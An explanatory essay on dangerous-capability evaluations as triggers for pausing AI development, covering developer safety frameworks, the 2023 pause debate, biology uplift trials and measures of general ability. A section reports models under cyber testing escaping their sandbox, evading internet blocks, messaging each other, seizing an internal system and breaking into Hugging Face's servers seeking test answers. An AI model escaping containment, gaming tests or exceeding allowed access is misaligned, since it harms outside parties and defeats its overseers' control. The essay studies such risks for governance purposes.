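# Dangerous-Capability Evaluations as Triggers for Stopping AI Development

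## What an evaluation trigger is and where the idea came from

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Since 2023, several developers of advanced AI have promised that if a model reaches a stated level of ability in such tests, they will add certain safeguards or hold the model back until it has them. Such a promise is called an if-then commitment, and the level of ability that triggers it is called a threshold. Developers publish both in safety frameworks, which are policy documents that each company writes for itself. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. Most such efforts remain voluntary.

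In Make-me-say, a game from Google DeepMind, a language model has to get a person to say a particular word in conversation, and the person does not know that this is the aim. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) mentions it among the first attempts to measure manipulation. The game is harmless, but winning takes some skill at steering people without their noticing, and a model with a great deal of that skill would be useful to a swindler or a propagandist.

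An ordinary benchmark could contain the same game, but developers would use the score differently and put less effort into raising it. Developers advertise high benchmark scores, whereas a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation is bad news and should change what they do next. Low scores also need more suspicion than they would on a benchmark. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may fail a test because it declines to try, and someone who stole the model could remove the refusals cheaply. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, wrote in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that less than 1 percent of the original training cost would almost certainly be enough. Testers therefore retrain the model, give it tools and refine their instructions to get its best performance, which the field calls elicitation. Even then, Anthropic conceded, nobody can put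 a true upper limit on what such a model can do, so a low score shows only that the testers did not find the ability.

Shevlane and colleagues wanted to test a model's propensity to do harm without being asked separately from its ability to do harm, and they expected the propensity tests to be harder to build. Their rule of thumb for deciding how much caution a model needs doesn't require measuring propensity. They proposed assuming that someone will misuse the model or that its aims are bad, and asking whether its abilities would then be enough to cause extreme harm.

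### From a described harm to a decision to resume

An evaluation score stops AI development only if people act on it. Before the test, people must describe a harm, build a test for it, and decide how to score it and where to set the threshold. Afterward, they must decide what the result means, stop the work, put safeguards in place and judge when the work can resume. Anthropic's 2023 policy had all of these parts, and its provisions on self-replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help) show how they fit together.

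| Link | Anthropic's 2023 provision for self-replication |
|---|---|
| Described harm | A model spreads and acts against the intentions of its designers or users |
| Test | Tasks that call for the basic abilities a model would need to gather resources and survive in the real world |
| Score | The overall success rate on those tasks |
| Threshold | 50 percent |
| Decision | Check whether the required security measures exist; if they do, activate them and carry on |
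| Stop | If they do not, pause training and investigate whether the test was too cautious |
| Safeguards | Security that makes theft of the model by criminals or terrorists unlikely, and costly even for states |
| Decision to resume | Restart once Anthropic has defined the next level of risk and the security measures are in place |

A model can cross a threshold during training between two tests, so Anthropic also planned to respond before a model got that far. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It aimed to set the test score that calls for a response low enough that a model reaching it would still need a sixfold increase in effective compute to reach the threshold. An evaluation triggers a response when its result reaches that score, or when the developer can no longer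 rule out that the model has reached the threshold.

An evaluation trigger fails if any part of it fails. A harm that nobody has described gets no test. A test with no threshold doesn't show when to stop, and crossing a threshold leads only to discussion if nobody is bound to act on it. If the developer has not decided what would justify resuming, the pause lasts until commercial pressure ends it. One commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), a post in favour of policies like Anthropic's, asked for much the same parts: named tests, stated consequences, and safeguards with reasons to think they would work. The commenter also asked for a way to deal with rivals who carry on, which no company can supply alone.

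The stop can take two forms. A release stop withholds a model from outside users while the developer continues working with it. A development stop halts the model's training, testing or internal use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) distinguished the two. Under it, OpenAI would grade models low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas of risk. With safeguards in place, a model had to score medium or below to be released and high or below to be developed further. A grade of high therefore meant a release stop, and critical meant a development stop. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one criterion for a high grade was help that enabled anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create such a threat. Help that enabled anyone at all to create a known threat was graded critical.

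Because OpenAI applied these rules to the score after safeguards, a model could have a dangerous ability and still go on sale, provided that the safeguards kept customers from using that ability. The trigger therefore depends on whether the safeguards are adequate for the model's abilities. A developer might also need to stop development itself, because withholding a model from customers does not prevent someone from stealing it from the company's servers, or prevent harm that it causes while the company's own staff are using it. Anthropic called these containment risks, since they come from merely possessing the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 keeps the two-step structure, requiring safeguards before release at the high level and during development at the critical level.

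### The documents of 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* came out in May 2023, with 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. Shevlane and colleagues used "extreme" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable political disruption. They listed nine abilities to test for, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and building new AI systems. They argued that sufficiently concerning results should delay a planned training run or pause one already under way, and they advised developers to avoid firm promises to customers and investors about release dates. But they set no numerical threshold and left open who would judge whether a result was concerning enough. They considered the tests necessary but not sufficient, and warned against trusting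 them too much.

Anthropic turned the proposal into a company rule with its policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. It borrowed the idea of graded safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. According to *Scaling AI Safely*, an analysis from the Federation of American Scientists, the testing group ARC Evals (now METR) helped write the policy and published a general outline of such policies a few days after it took effect. OpenAI's framework followed on 18 December, with a similar structure but different terms. OpenAI described its risk areas as a minimal set of "tripwires" and admitted that its estimates of where the levels lay were speculative.

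Both companies have since rewritten their policies, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.1 by April of that year. The basic arrangement has remained the same. Development continues by default, and a test result can interrupt it. Many people who worried about AI thought the default should be reversed.

### Pause now, or pause when a test fires

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI companies to pause the training of their largest systems for six months. About 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. West (2023) then invited a group of researchers and campaigners to debate the merits of a pause in *Debate series* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised the debate in *Pause For Thought* (2023) and reported that the organisers could find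 nobody to defend a six-month pause. Most people thought the companies would need longer than that to prepare their next big models anyway. Hardware would keep improving during a pause, so progress might resume with a jump, and any company or country that ignored the pause would gain ground. The debate moved on to when a pause should begin and what should end it.

Those who favoured a conditional pause wanted development to continue until an evaluation triggered a stop. Their main argument was that people could agree on it. Hardly anyone objects to the principle that very dangerous systems should not be built, and a company that commits to a conditional pause gives up only possible future gains, not a product it is already selling. People who doubt that AI will ever become dangerous can also agree, since they expect the condition never to be met. Supporters also thought a later pause would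 help safety research. They argued that development could be paused only once or twice, and that researchers would learn more during a pause if they had more advanced models to study. Alexander called this the surgical pause and said its weakness is that nobody may know when dangerous AI is close.

Opponents challenged that point in the comments on West's announcement. A forum user posting as Otto thought the two camps differed less than they believed, because an evaluation that finds something dangerous must lead to a pause anyway, so the choice was about when to pause. Otto compared waiting for the tests to walking towards a cliff in thick mist and planning to halt at the last moment. Halting would also take time, since thousands of employees, several governments and the public would all have to be persuaded. Rafael Harth, another commenter, thought the evaluation route strongly inferior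 because it "relies on a lot more conjunction". It works only if people still care when models become dangerous, the scheme is still relevant by then, and the tests work.

Invented numbers show the force of the conjunction argument. If each of the eight links in the table had a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 43 percent of the time. Real links are not independent, which can help or hurt. A company that tests well is probably more likely to obey the result, but a commercial race can weaken the testing, the threshold and the will to stop all at once. An immediate pause also depends on a long chain. As Alexander described it, governments would have to ban the largest models, track specialised chips, restrict their export and find a way to deal with countries that refused to join. Hardly any of this existed in 2023. Harth's comparison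 therefore seems to deserve less weight than his list of what can break.

Tom McGrath, replying to Otto, argued that the uncertainty would shrink because each round of testing shows how scores relate to effects in the world. He added that concrete results can persuade sceptics, among whom he counted himself. Holly Elmore, who campaigned for a pause, asked how this improved the ability to stop and what anyone would do when a test came back positive. Hers was the better question, because McGrath had explained what people would learn from testing but not how that knowledge would lead to a stop. Lukas Gloor suggested combining an immediate slowdown with evaluations. Developers would treat even rudimentary attempts at deception as a warning, and they would need good evaluation results before going further, so a missing or doubtful result would keep the slowdown in place.

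Harth's conditions have been met unevenly since. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. But several companies did act in 2025 when their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They added safeguards and released the models, which fell well short of the pause that people had been arguing about.

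Both camps in the debate mostly spoke of "a pause" as though it were clear who would pause. The ambiguity surfaced in a short exchange on the same forum in October 2023, under *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high* (Colbourn, 2023), which called for an indefinite worldwide stop. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, replied that a global stop seemed unworkable to him and that he preferred policies like Anthropic's, enforced by governments. A user posting as Akash asked what would happen when an evaluation was triggered, and whether the government could then order a national pause. Hubinger presumed that only the company concerned would have to stop scaling up its models, while others still in compliance could continue.

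Akash accepted this for a danger like hacking skill, but not for signs that a model could replicate itself, seek power or build better AI systems. Hubinger thought it would be enough to halt the leading company, even if between three and ten others were only months behind. The leader would have to show that it understood its model well enough to continue. If it could not, the others would catch up and get stuck at the same point, which should be safe as long as the thresholds were in the right place. Under a separate proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, other developers would instead pause related work whenever one model fails its tests.

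Hubinger's answer depends on the limit being safely below the point of danger, because several companies would end up holding models right at that limit. Each company's tests would have to be good enough to detect when a model reaches that limit, and every developer near the frontier would have to be under the same rule. At the time of the exchange, Anthropic was the only one that had published such a policy.

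## What a test for one harm can miss

A company can detect a dangerous model only by measuring the ability that makes it dangerous, and any single test measures very little. Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps beginners with the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. The test does not measure the model's ability to help with hacking or cause any other harm outside biology. It may also leave out other steps towards the same weapon, such as getting materials, and other people who might build one, such as trained biologists. Because it covers only what the model can do for someone who asks, it misses what the model tends to do unasked. And if the developer runs the test only to decide on release, the result may come too late to prevent harm during training or testing. The narrowness problem is the gap between the few harms that developers test for and all the ways a model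 could cause severe harm.

Even within its own small area, the test with beginners is hard to run and hard to interpret.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Testers of this kind want to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the resources they already had. The largest laboratory trial of uplift so far comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and divided them at random into two groups. One group of 76 had the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 also had the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

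The participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They worked alone on stand-in tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

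Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without (6.6 percent) finished the three core tasks. The models seem to have helped more with the easier parts. In the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 69 percent of those with models succeeded and 55 percent of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 63 percent, a statistically significant difference. Those with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 steps and found that the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

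"No significant difference" is therefore a weak result here. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 19 percent of people to finish the core tasks without models and 40 percent with them. Because so few finished, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A developer could reasonably conclude that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but not that they gave no help.

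Other laboratory trials have been much smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a December 2025 pilot study in which employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory had to make a common bacterium produce a small protein, though they had never done such work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published uplift studies, lists a pilot with five people in each group whose results tended to favour the model, but which was too small to be conclusive. It also lists an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift.

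### Why written tests point the other way

Results from written biology tests are more worrying. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that the leading models score about 52 percent on a virology test, compared with about 22 percent for experts.

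Those scores are for models working alone, but people using models also do well on written problems. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. For four of the sets, the researchers also had scores from experts working without models, and the novices with models beat the experts on three. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were also available to the participants at Active Site. Models of the same generation thus helped novices greatly with written problems but gave little measurable help with laboratory work.

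*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such estimates directly. The 4.16 is a ratio of accuracy on questions, while the 1.4 is a ratio of the chances of completing a physical task. But this difference does not explain why people who can get expert answers from a model cannot do much with them in a laboratory.

One reason is that experts write the questions. They use the right technical terms and supply the details that matter, whereas a beginner has to work out what to ask and then notice when the answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models. At Active Site, 40 percent of participants with models never uploaded a picture, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Physical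 skill matters too. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because it is easier to show someone how to handle cells than to describe it.

The models also gave bad advice. In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the Active Site trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked at a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 participants with access to models as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which seemed to show that poor manual skill was the main obstacle.

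But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a workable method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 percent, about twice the rate that the original count implied. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that wrong advice may account for part of the low uplift. They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Better models don't improve a beginner's manual skill, but their advice has probably already removed some of what held people back in 2025, so the trial's results are probably less reassuring now.

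A laboratory trial is also slow. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, but the results came out in February 2026, when the models were no longer the newest. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as an estimate of the greatest harm the most capable models could do. A developer can give a written test to every new model, but it then has to guess how much of the measured ability would carry over to laboratory work.

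*Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 by the AI developer Reflection, shows the kind of evidence a company may have in practice. Before releasing its Beam model, Reflection ran a small trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, with help from either Beam or the existing Chinese model Kimi K3. The grading scheme listed 14 things that a workable plan should contain. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection acknowledged that the results were not statistically significant. Because it compares the two models with each other, a trial like this can show whether Beam would add to the help Kimi K3 already offers, but not how much either model would help a novice compared with having neither.

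### Other people and other routes

The biological thresholds in safety frameworks cover more than laboratory work by beginners. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for models that significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it. The Active Site trial is relevant to making a weapon, but nothing in it corresponded to using one. The organisers also supplied the laboratory, did not include buying materials, and did not ask anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project.

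Anthropic's other biological threshold concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists such a project would otherwise need. A trial with beginners provides almost no evidence about whether a model can replace a specialist. The trials at Active Site and Los Alamos both recruited people without laboratory training, so neither can show what a model adds for someone who already knows how to grow cells and can tell good advice from bad.

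One argument for testing novices first is that they far outnumber experts, and a novice who becomes capable is a new danger, while an expert could have done harm before. But a trained person needs less help to reach the same point, so a model may make some experts dangerous well before it can do much for a beginner. A developer that waits for uplift among novices could therefore recognise the danger late. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* further distinguishes between lone actors, organised groups, insiders and states. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, whereas organised groups can combine that help with skills and equipment they already have. Insiders can bypass the checks that keep strangers out. States may gain little relative to what they can already do, yet a small improvement could matter more in a programme with specialists and advanced laboratories.

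The help may also come through specialised biology models, which work with genetic sequences or protein structures instead of ordinary language. Using them once required some expertise. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that general models that write and run code now make such tools easier for novices to use and let experts try far more designs. These general models could also help people remove a tool's safeguards or build a new tool for a harmful purpose. An evaluator who only asks the general model questions about virology would miss this.

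Some testers have started to look at these routes. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio gave OpenAI's model biology questions and multi-step tasks, such as designing proteins with specialised tools and writing code for a laboratory robot. On three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests, the model beat every model SecureBio had tested before.

The specialised tools deserve attention because of what experts have done with them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an experiment published in August 2026 in which researchers used models trained on genomes to design viruses that infect bacteria. They generated thousands of candidates, made and tested nearly 300, and got 16 that worked. The researchers needed specially adapted models, a great deal of laboratory work and their own expertise, so the result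 is little evidence of what a beginner could do. It does show that the most advanced use of AI in this field has been by experts, whom the trials with novices leave out.

### How much a short list leaves uncovered

Every example so far has involved biological weapons, but a dangerous ability may appear first in another area. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it will appear first in one of five areas, with a 35 percent chance for biology and 25, 20, 10 and 10 percent for the other four. Suppose also that each test catches 80 percent of the cases in its own area and none outside it.

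| Areas tested | Caught | Missed in a tested area | Missed in an untested area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology only | 28% | 7% | 65% |
| The three likeliest | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| All five | 80% | 20% | 0% |

A developer that tests only biology catches 80 percent of the 35 percent of cases that arise there, or 28 percent of all cases. Making that test perfect would add 7 points, while adding an ordinary test in the second area would add 20. Testing the three most likely areas catches 64 percent of cases, and 20 of the 36 points missed are in areas with no test. So if a dangerous ability has appeared and all three tests find nothing, the ability is more likely than not in an untested area.

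The arithmetic assumes that somebody has already named all five areas, which makes it too favorable to the developer. But it may also understate how much one test can reveal, because abilities tend to improve together as models get better. An alarming biology score could therefore give a developer reason to look harder at hacking.

Models improve unevenly, which makes a test for one harm a less reliable warning of others. Bengio and colleagues describe leading systems that excel at some difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones. CSIS gives a reason to expect models to improve faster at hacking than at biology. A cyberattack can happen entirely on computers, and developers can easily check during training whether code works, while biology still requires materials and physical experiments. A developer that relied on its biology tests to warn it about hacking would probably learn of the danger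 too late.

### A list that changed: cyber operations at Anthropic

Developers revise their lists and can remove an area shortly before it matters. A rewritten version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund compared it with the old version for GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic had split chemical and biological weapons into novel and existing kinds and had added sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive work. It had removed radiological and nuclear risks and all references to cyber operations. Anthropic gave no reason in the new policy. Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic might have come to see these risks as unlikely to end in catastrophe.

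Before it rewrote its policy, Anthropic had never had a working trigger for cyber operations. The old policy did not make them a formal category with a threshold and required safeguards. It listed them as an ability under "active assessment", which committed Anthropic to keep assessing them, and the rewrite removed that commitment.

In April Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at hacking. Yet it did not restore cyber operations to its list of thresholds that spring or early summer. Its summaries of the revisions up to May do not mention cyber operations, and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research.

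Anthropic still acted on Mythos despite the omission. Its policy also lets it discuss other dangers in its regular Risk Reports, since the four thresholds are only the minimum that a report must cover. But its restraint over hacking rested on the company's judgement at the time, so outsiders had no previously published threshold to hold it to.

### When the test itself does the harm

Cyber operations were on OpenAI's list, and the company was testing for them when the harm occurred. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had left off the safeguards used in its public products because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

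The models escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's working infrastructure, apparently looking for the test answers. OpenAI had not intended them to attack anyone outside the test. According to OpenAI's later technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

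Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cyber ability under its Preparedness Framework, one level below Critical. The other, which did most of the damage, was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI gave no rating for the prototype in its disclosure.

OpenAI was already tracking the ability. It had a category for hacking, a test for it and a High rating for one of the two models. But a High rating calls for safeguards only before release. It did not require OpenAI to contain a model during internal work, and a prototype that would never go on sale had no release to hold back. OpenAI did isolate its tests as an ordinary security measure, but the isolation failed.

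ExploitGym also measured only whether the models could break into systems when told to in a test. The incident depended on their propensity to keep looking for a solution after hitting a barrier. OpenAI had seen signs of that propensity for weeks. During training in May, models that needed the internet to finish their tasks had tried to get around the block on access, and by 26 May some had succeeded. They had also begun leaving messages for one another on an internal system. An internal team noticed some of this.

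On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that models had taken control of the internal system. The company shut the system down and made repairs. Cyber testing resumed on 7 July, and models reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity behind the break-in until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signs could have triggered an earlier response.

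None of those signs was a score on a dangerous-capability evaluation, so no capability threshold applied to them. The staff on duty in June had to decide whether the signs were serious enough to halt a test. OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it only after the break-in. This stopped development of one model, but the trigger was an accident rather than an evaluation.

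The incident is weaker evidence about public products. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses with customers, which was switched off here, would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. But testers have good reason to switch off such protections when they want to find the limit of a model's ability. Doing so becomes more dangerous as models become more capable, and a developer has to decide whether a test is safe to start before seeing its result.

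### Why narrow tests are still worth having

Developers should still test for specific harms rather than ask whether a model is dangerous in general because, as CSIS rightly argues, an impressive skill is dangerous only if it removes an obstacle between a particular person and a particular harm. A model can write propaganda in bulk, for example, without giving the propagandist an audience that trusts it. CSIS therefore wants testers to state the harm, who might cause it and what that person already has, and then to say which obstacle the model removes and which remain. Without those details, a test measures only how capable a model is, and nobody knows what to do about the score.

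People can also check the results of a narrow test, which they can't do with a general sense that models are becoming risky. Active Site's researchers registered their main measure of success before the participants began, so they could not choose a more striking one afterwards. They also kept chat logs and notebooks, and more than a year later another team used these records to show that part of the accepted explanation was wrong.

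Specific results are also harder to argue away. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at all four of its thresholds, and it says that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed one. It admits that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. A company that wants to release a model can nearly always produce an argument that its own managers find strong, but it has a harder time explaining away a number that it said beforehand would make it stop.

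These are good reasons to act when a narrow test gives an alarming result, but much weaker reasons to relax when it does not. A clear result in a trial with beginners supports a claim only about beginners, the tasks they attempted and the models they used. To claim more, developers need evidence about other users, other harms and how the model behaves during development.

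## Ways to widen the set of triggers

Developers can narrow the gap in their testing by covering more kinds of harm. They can also add triggers that work even if nobody has named the harm in advance, such as a measure of general ability, an accident, or a judgement about overall risk. These broader triggers miss fewer dangers, but they also fire on progress that turns out to be harmless, and a developer that wants to carry on can dispute them more easily.

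### More harms on the list

The leading developers disagree about which harms belong on the list. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. "Under study" means OpenAI is researching the area but has not set full thresholds for it.

| Harm or ability | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
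|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | None | Under study | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | None | Threshold | Threshold |
| Large-scale manipulation of people | None | None | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Models that undermine human control | Threshold | Under study | Exploratory threshold |

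OpenAI had a category for persuasion in 2023 and dropped it in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added its threshold for manipulation.

When a developer has defined a category of dangerous capability, it can compare an alarming result with that definition. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, explains that a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level of cyber ability if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hard targets when given only a general goal. When OpenAI tested its Astra model in August 2026, it could compare the results with this definition, and it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

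Testing properly for a new category of harm can take far more resources than adding it to a policy. Active Site needed 153 participants and a laboratory to study one part of one biological threat. A developer that lengthens its list without hiring more testers will run shallower tests. In the invented example with five areas of danger, three tests with an 80 percent success rate caught 64 percent of cases. If spreading the same staff over all five areas cut each test's success rate to 60 percent, the longer list would catch only 60 percent of cases. It would also still leave out harms that nobody has thought of.

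### Measures of general ability

Many serious harms would require a model to complete long and difficult work, so a measure of general ability can give warning of a harm that nobody has listed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the best-known measure, the time horizon. METR gives models more than a hundred software tasks, estimates how long human experts need for each, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

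p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time an expert needs, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon.

In March 2025 the best public models had a time horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model with a 27-hour horizon would fail half the time on tasks of that length, so it would not be reliable for them. If b were 1, the same model would reach an 80 percent success rate only on tasks of up to about seven hours.

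A developer could recheck its containment and its list of harms whenever the time horizon doubles, which at the current pace is about three times a year. Such a rule might have led OpenAI to re-examine the isolation of its cyber tests before its models broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI could not have learned from the time horizon that isolation was the weak point. A time horizon of 27 hours also does not show whether a model is closer to building a weapon or to breaking into a bank.

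The figure is also uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that the results depend more on analysis choices as models run out of hard tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) examines errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

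At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a measurement error of a factor of 2.3 equals about 4.3 months of progress. An alarm set at a fixed number of hours could go off about four months too early or too late. An alarm set relative to an earlier model would be off by much less, because the same error would affect both measurements.

A more serious weakness is that the time horizon is less general than its name implies. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. Progress elsewhere may be slower. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. Kelly Hong's *How good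 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's daily work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general ability. A trigger that relied on the time horizon could therefore fire because models had become better at programming, yet fail to fire when a model became dangerously persuasive.

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is a cruder measure, but a developer can estimate it before training begins. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26. Crossing either threshold gives the developer extra duties but does not require it to stop.

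A fixed threshold for training compute becomes a worse measure of capability as training methods improve. Anthropic's policy uses the example of a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations to train two years earlier with a ninth of the compute, about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, which is far below California's threshold. Training compute also leaves out what a model gains after training from better tools or from more compute when it runs. And a harmless model trained with enough compute would still cross the threshold.

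### AI that speeds up AI research

A threshold for automated AI research covers one ability but is meant to guard against many harms. Anthropic has one because automated AI research could by itself speed up progress so much that all the other threats on the company's list, and more, develop very quickly. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. A trigger at this threshold could warn developers before a dangerous ability appears in any of the areas they test.

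Anthropic used to have two thresholds for automated AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced both thresholds with one, the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". As Williams and Freund point out, this was how Anthropic had previously defined the higher threshold. The change removed the lower threshold, along with a promise to explain, once a model crossed it, how the company had dealt with the risks.

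After readers asked what Anthropic meant by doubling, it explained in April that it meant the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. Anthropic's own example helps show why the difference is large. If compute grows threefold and methods become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and two normal years give an 81-fold gain. Fitting that into one year while compute still grows threefold would require methods to become 27 times as efficient. That is three normal years of progress on methods (3 × 3 × 3), so work on methods would have to move at three times its normal pace.

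Researchers would have to speed up even more, because they also need computing power for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that it would take four to nine times the labour, and perhaps ten now that the easier ideas are used up. By the same arithmetic, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress by only about 21 percent.

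Internal statistics can look dramatic while the threshold is still far away. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Much of that code may do little to improve models, and the figure alone doesn't measure how fast capabilities are improving.

Under the current policy, models cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and further acceleration is likely if the trend continues. For the normal rate, Anthropic must estimate how fast progress would have been without much help from AI, and also use the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed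 much. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

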